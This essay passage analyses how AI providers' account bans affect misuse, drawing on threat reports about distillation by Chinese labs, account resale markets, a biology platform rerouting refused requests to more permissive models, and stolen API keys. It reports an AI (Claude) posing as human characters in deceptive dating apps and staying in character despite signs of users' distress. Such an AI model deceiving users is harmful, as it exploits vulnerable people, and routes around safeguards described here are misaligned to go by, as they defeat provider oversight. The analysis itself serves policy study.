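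Departures can still affect misuse, because a provider can no longer see what an attacker is doing once the attacker switches to a model on their own computer. When a legitimate researcher makes the same switch, the provider loses a customer but nobody else is worse off. Koebler's examples concern legitimate researchers and do not show how many attackers also left.

Public complaints are also a poor source of evidence of rule-breaking, because someone who hopes to get an account back is unlikely to admit to opening another under a false name.

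Famous cases also cannot show how common mistakes are. Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, and only a handful of those customers became well known. Journalists are more likely to cover a suspension if the customer is prominent, the mistake looks absurd or the provider has apologised.

The same selection makes it hard to judge whether publicity speeds up appeals. Steinberger, Belo and Noah all regained access within a day of complaining publicly. Another developer had shared Noah's post, and a Google DeepMind employee promised that developer that the company would fix the problem. But log4j's case also attracted wide attention, and OpenAI still took 11 days. Most customers have only the appeal form. A fair comparison would need the decision times for similar appeals that nobody publicised.

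Google could learn more from its February reversal than outsiders can from complaints. It restored a large group of customers at about the same time, so the length of each suspension depended mainly on when Google had caught the customer. Google could test whether customers suspended for two weeks were less likely to reconnect a prohibited tool than those suspended for a few days. It would have to account for customers who never came back and for the possibility that it caught the heaviest users first.

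## What threat reports and the resale market show about responses to bans

AI providers publish threat reports about misuse they have found and stopped. The offenders in these reports often opened another account after losing one, whereas people who lose an account in a public dispute usually want it back. The reports contain the most direct evidence of displacement among AI users, and investigations of the market in resold access help explain why returning is so easy.

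### How providers choose their cases

A provider's investigation starts with a lead about an account. The leads behind Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) included a blocked request about a dangerous virus and tips from OpenAI and from researchers who track Russia's Wagner Group. Investigators then look for linked accounts, try to identify the people behind them, ban the accounts and share what they learned with other companies and governments. The provider publishes only some of the results.

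Threat reports include only offenders the provider has noticed, so they probably underrepresent the most careful ones. Anthropic also says that its published cases are the most notable and novel it has found, rather than typical misuse. Nimmo and colleagues likewise based their account of users linked to the Chinese government on a selection of OpenAI's bans.

A rare exception shows how misleading this selection can be. Anthropic's September report describes five worrying biology projects. But when Anthropic checked 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

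The selection matters even more for what happens after a ban, because a provider can't distinguish an offender who gives up from one who returns unnoticed, and has nothing to report about either. A provider that banned 1,000 fraud operations could publish the same three stories about returning offenders whether 50 or 900 came back. Threat reports can therefore show that displacement happens, and sometimes how fast, but not how often.

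Outsiders cannot inspect the provider's logs, so they also have to trust its account. Anthropic has a stake in some of its findings because it competes with the Chinese companies it accuses and uses the accusations to argue for restricting exports of advanced chips to China.

### Chinese labs that trained on Claude's outputs

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. AI companies often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but distilling Claude without permission breaks one of Anthropic's access rules. Like OpenAI, Anthropic defends its ban partly on safety grounds.

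In its February announcement, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges (requests and their answers) with Claude. All three labs appeared again in the September report.

| Lab | Exchanges reported in February | Activity reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days of July |
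| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million exchanges from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | A reselling service run through a shell company; no count |

The increases may partly reflect better detection. They also cover more than one kind of activity, since Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own models' work. Still, neither bans nor public exposure seems to have stopped the labs.

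The largest case involved operators affiliated with Alibaba, who, according to Anthropic, used Claude's written-out reasoning to train Alibaba's Qwen models. They relied mainly on two pools of fraudulent accounts, and when Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, they quickly moved their traffic to the second. Anthropic observed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, peaking at nearly 3 million a day.

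Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already told US senators in June about 25,000 fake accounts. According to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026), those accounts conducted about 28.8 million exchanges from April 22 to June 5, an average of 640,000 a day. The September figure averages 1.6 million a day. The periods overlap, so adding the totals would count some exchanges twice. Anthropic may also have traced more traffic to Alibaba by September, but nothing in the figures suggests that losing thousands of accounts ended the campaign.

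Losing the accounts may not have cost much. Okta, which sells login and identity software, found a seller offering a newly created account on an AI video service for $40, though the seller had a history of cheating customers. At that price, 5,000 replacements would cost $200,000, a small expense for a company developing its own AI models, and buying in bulk would probably be cheaper. A lab would lose much more if a provider could recognise it whichever account it used, which is why Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one by one.

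Stronger safeguards on particular models had a clearer effect. Zhipu, another Chinese lab, first tried to extract the cybersecurity abilities of Claude Fable. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up after Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards.

This is unusually good evidence that differences between models and providers influence where misuse goes, because Anthropic reports the reason for the switch as well as its timing. The unevenness determined which model Zhipu targeted next, but it did not make Zhipu willing to break the rules, since Zhipu was already breaking them.

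### Offenders who came back

Nimmo and colleagues describe an operation they call Stop News, which OpenAI first exposed in October 2024. It published pro-Russian material on websites that posed as news outlets in Africa and Britain, and appeared to be the work of a marketing company. A year later OpenAI reported that the operation had returned to ChatGPT and been banned again. By then it was producing far fewer images with OpenAI's tools and writing scripts for videos that it made with another company's model.

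Scam centres also very often respond to a disruption by trying to start again with some changes, according to Nimmo and colleagues. After WhatsApp banned its fake investment groups, one operation, probably in Cambodia, used ChatGPT to write messages to its targets that blamed the ban on false reports from a competitor. An outsider who saw only those messages might have thought the operation had been wrongly banned.

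Some offenders also turned up at more than one provider. Nimmo and colleagues linked an influence operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025 to one that OpenAI had banned in 2024. In 2026, OpenAI told Anthropic about an offender who had returned to OpenAI's platform. The tip led Anthropic to a person using Claude to write batches of 50 political posts meant to look like the views of ordinary Kenyans.

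These links do not prove displacement, because the offenders may have used both companies' models from the start. Nimmo and colleagues noted in February 2026 that people sometimes use different AI models for different parts of the same operation. Only dated records from both companies could show whether displacement occurred.

In May 2026 Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. It traced the request to an AI platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Anthropic banned every account it could link to the platform, but the operator regained access within days.

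The operator had already arranged for a competitor's model to handle requests that Claude refused. After the ban, the operator changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models from the start. The bans and refusals therefore seem to have moved the most sensitive work to providers less likely to stop it. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, since similar research could lead to vaccines.

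Displacement can still make misuse less dangerous. Anthropic found another researcher planning to adapt bird flu viruses to mammals. The researcher broke the company's rules, but safeguards on its newer models confined the researcher to its weakest ones, which Anthropic thinks were useful mainly for clerical work, data analysis and planning.

A ban can also come too late to stop the misuse. A consultant used Claude to design a system for Mali's intelligence service that could monitor about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, but the finished system ran on local models and kept working.

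### A network of deceptive dating apps

Most of these offenders used AI for their own operations, but Anthropic's September report also describes a developer whose products broke harm rules. The developer, an app studio in China, built more than 20 dating apps whose users believed they were talking to real people. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 invented characters in conversations with at least 25,000 users. It wrote about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most about 94 per user. The apps limited how many messages people could send and charged them for more.

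The studio used different companies' models for different jobs. Claude handled the conversations. A smaller model suggested replies for paid workers, who also took the video calls, which Claude could not do, and an image model made the profile pictures. Each exchange with Claude looked like ordinary role-play, and the text showed neither the payments nor the deception. In a few sampled conversations, Claude identified in its reasoning that a user was seriously ill or distressed, but it stayed in character.

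This division of labour makes it harder to enforce rules consistently, even between providers with identical policies. The company that supplied the pictures may have seen no sign of fraud. If Anthropic alone had banned the studio, the apps would have needed only a new model for the conversations. Anthropic shared its findings with the other AI companies for this reason, but did not state in its report whether the apps continued.

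Nothing in the case suggests that uneven enforcement drove the studio to deceive people. The studio could make money from every extra message, and it reached Claude through resellers whose accounts were easy to replace. However, its success could put pressure on honest competitors. A companion app that admits its characters are artificial may lose customers to one that lies, much as honest Amazon sellers lose business to rivals with fake reviews. Anthropic's investigators did not look at the studio's competitors, so they would not have seen any such pressure.

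### A study of 832 banned accounts

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, a larger group than the case studies cover. About two-thirds had used Claude to prepare for attacks, for example by writing malware, while 6.5% had used it to move deeper into a network after breaking in.

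The share of offenders whom Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six. Anthropic thinks AI is making attackers more dangerous, but the share can rise without an increase in the number of dangerous attackers. If a provider caught 100 attackers in the first period, 33 of them serious, and 50 in the second, 28 of them serious, the share would rise to 56% while the number of serious attackers fell. That could happen if bans discouraged amateurs but not professionals.

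Anthropic also selected these accounts because it knew enough about them to assess their techniques. If its investigators spent more time on serious cases in the second period, the share would rise for that reason alone.

The study found no link between an offender's risk level and whether they used the API, the chat app or Claude Code, so it gives no reason to think that attackers who use the API are more dangerous than others. It does not report how many of the 832 had been banned before, what they did afterwards or whether they thought Anthropic treated them fairly, so it cannot show how enforcement affected their willingness to break the rules.

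### The market for resold access

Many of the offenders in Anthropic's September report bought access from resellers, who also serve a much larger number of ordinary customers. A reseller passes its customers' requests to the provider under its own accounts. Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* describes resellers who advertise openly on shopping and messaging apps and charge as little as a tenth of the official price. Their buyers include professors, students, hobbyists, technology workers and companies that build Claude into their products.

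Resellers can charge so little partly because they get cheap access through such means as free trials, flat-fee subscriptions and stolen credit cards. Some may also make money by selling their customers' conversations as training data. Qian reports that Chinese developers say this happens, but Qian could not verify how common it is. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese lab, used conversations bought from data vendors, so at least some of this trade seems to be real.

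Nobody has measured the whole resale market. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined papers from two leading AI conferences in 2024 and identified 92 projects that used a language model's API, 21 of which used at least one unofficial reseller. A wider search found 17 such services in 187 papers, most of whose authors worked in places such as China that the main American providers exclude. These figures describe academics who publish their code, and the share among commercial developers could be much higher or lower.

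The English-language services that Okta found were small. One charged 5–15% of the official price for Claude and had 881 users, according to data it left exposed. Another had fewer than 1,000 users. Okta says Chinese-language services appear to be more numerous and much larger.

Bans disrupt this market but don't shut it down. Qian explains that different people supply the accounts, run the service and find the customers, so a banned reseller can have a replacement ready within hours. However, four of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues identified had closed by the time they finished their paper.

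Resale weakens the distinction between harm rules and access rules. A student who buys cheap access to Claude for homework harms nobody directly, but the student's money helps fund a service that more dangerous customers can use. Anthropic traced one application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Banning that reseller would also cut off customers who had done nothing dangerous, but without a ban Anthropic would have little idea who was asking about viruses.

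### Profit, exclusion or resentment?

Theories that blame misuse on uneven enforcement require a developer to follow the rules, then suffer or see unfair treatment, and then start breaking them. Other explanations don't require that sequence, since a developer may break rules for profit, because the provider excludes its country, or because losing an account costs little. The table compares these explanations with the main cases.

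| Case | Profit | Exclusion | Little lasting loss from a ban | Resentment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese labs | Better models at lower cost | Anthropic does not sell to them | Alibaba had a second pool of accounts | None reported |
| Biology platform | Researchers were valued customers | Its users were in unsupported countries | Back within days | None reported |
| Dating apps | Users paid for more messages | Based in China, but the deception would break the rules anywhere | Resellers supplied replaceable accounts | None reported |
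| Stop News | Apparently run by a marketing company | OpenAI does not serve Russia | Back within a year | None reported |
| Scam centres | Theft from victims | Unclear | Often restart after a disruption | Blamed a ban on false reports, probably as an excuse |

None of these reported cases involves a developer who followed the rules until a provider treated it unfairly. The closest case is a team of Russian freelancers who used most of their Claude accounts only for ordinary work and began designing an autonomous drone swarm in May 2026. But Anthropic does not allow access from Russia, so they were already breaking an access rule. They also claimed to have funding from Russia's defence ministry, which would be a sufficient motive on its own.

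The lack of reported resentment is fairly weak evidence, because threat investigators seldom learn people's motives. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of users, probably in China, who used ChatGPT to write propaganda about American technology. OpenAI says it cannot determine why they chose an American model over a Chinese one. One group was connected to social media accounts that falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. OpenAI thinks these claims served China's interests in its competition with the United States, and does not report an earlier ban that they might have been revenge for.

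The deterrence formula also explains what happened without assuming any resentment, because these offenders had a lot to gain and could replace their accounts cheaply. Those in excluded countries would have had no access at all if they had obeyed the rules, so even a provider that never made a mistake would have given them no reward for compliance.

Regional bans explain who needs to evade access rules better than they explain what those people do with the access. A Chinese student who uses Claude to write an essay and a Chinese lab that uses it to train a rival model break the same access rule. If Anthropic opened its service to China, the student would become a legitimate customer, but the lab would still be breaking Anthropic's terms, because even a lab in California needs permission to train a rival model on Claude's outputs.

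### Whether ordinary buyers show contagion

Price and exclusion can explain most of the demand for resold access. Okta lists buyers' reasons as cost, access and some anonymity. Willison (2026), summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard, cites cheap access, regional limits and, in some cases, a wish to collect training data. Neither source mentions anger at a provider or a belief that everyone else is cheating.

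The savings alone are large enough to explain why developers buy from resellers. Suppose a developer would pay $1,000 a month at official prices and a reseller charges $100. If the provider bans the reseller's account, the developer loses only its prepaid credit with the reseller and some working time. Even if it lost $100 of credit every month, it would still save $800.

Resold access may be a worse deal than it looks, because buyers cannot be sure which model they are getting. Zhang and colleagues tested three resellers and found that 11 of 24 models failed a check of whether they were the models advertised. On a medical test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official API and about 37% through the resellers. A developer who noticed the difference might return to the official service, which would reduce violations without any action by the provider.

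The small size of the English-language services suggests that being unable to buy access legally drives customers to resellers more than price does. If price were the only attraction, discounts of 70–90% should also attract many developers in countries where they can buy access legally. But Okta found only a fraction of the services on offer, and Chinese buyers may differ in other ways, such as having less money or more difficulty paying an American company.

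Contagion could still add to this demand, because the trade is so open that a Chinese developer can easily see others using resold access without punishment. Such visibility is rare among API developers. Researchers who publish code containing a reseller's address may also spread the practice by accident, since anyone who reuses the code could copy the address too. Zhang and colleagues do not treat using these services as misconduct in itself, partly because researchers may have no affordable or legal alternative.

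Contagion is perhaps most plausible among the Chinese labs. Anthropic accused seven of them of distillation in September, and they compete with each other. A lab that believed its rivals were improving their models this way without lasting punishment would be in much the same position as an honest Amazon seller whose competitors cheat. However, seven labs with the same opportunity and incentive might also have each decided on their own to distill.

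One way to separate these explanations is to look at a change in Anthropic's rules. On September 5, 2025, according to Qian, Anthropic barred companies that are more than 50% owned by firms from unsupported regions, wherever they operate. A Chinese-owned company in Singapore could therefore lose access overnight while a neighbouring company without such owners kept it.

If losing access drives demand for resellers, companies that lost it should have turned to resellers soon afterwards, and similar companies that kept it should not have. If the practice also spreads between companies, those that kept their access should have started buying from resellers too, especially where they worked closely with excluded companies. This would be evidence of spread only if resellers' prices had not fallen, because lower prices could produce the same pattern. Researchers might see some of this in public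 code, as Zhang and colleagues did, although most companies keep their code private.

### Stolen keys and innocent developers

Some apparent offenders are victims of theft. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacker who attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen API keys. In another case, criminals linked to the group ShinyHunters stole a key from a company they had broken into and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In both cases, the provider's records would at first have linked the attacks to the keys' owners.

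Resellers can steal keys as well as trade in stolen ones. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group offered cheap access to Claude, but gave its customers a different model and stole their Anthropic logins to sell to other resellers. A developer who broke an access rule to save money could then be suspected of someone else's cyberattack.

Suspending the owner of a stolen key is a mistake about identity, so it should do little to weaken deterrence. The risk of suspension may even encourage developers to protect their keys better. It may also discourage some from offering AI products at all. Willison, who builds such products, was already wary of releasing them publicly because a stranger could run up a large bill. He became more wary when he learned that resellers profit from finding unprotected products. He wants providers to let developers set strict spending limits on their keys.

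Stolen keys can also make enforcement look more effective than it is. Suppose a provider warns 100 developers whose keys were used for cyberattacks, and 30 of them had their keys stolen and now replace them. Those 30 will have no further violations. If half of the 70 real attackers continue, the provider will record a recidivism rate of 35%, when the true rate among attackers is 50%. Separating confirmed thefts from other violations would correct this. It would also keep the violation off the victims' records, where it could lead to a harsher penalty later.
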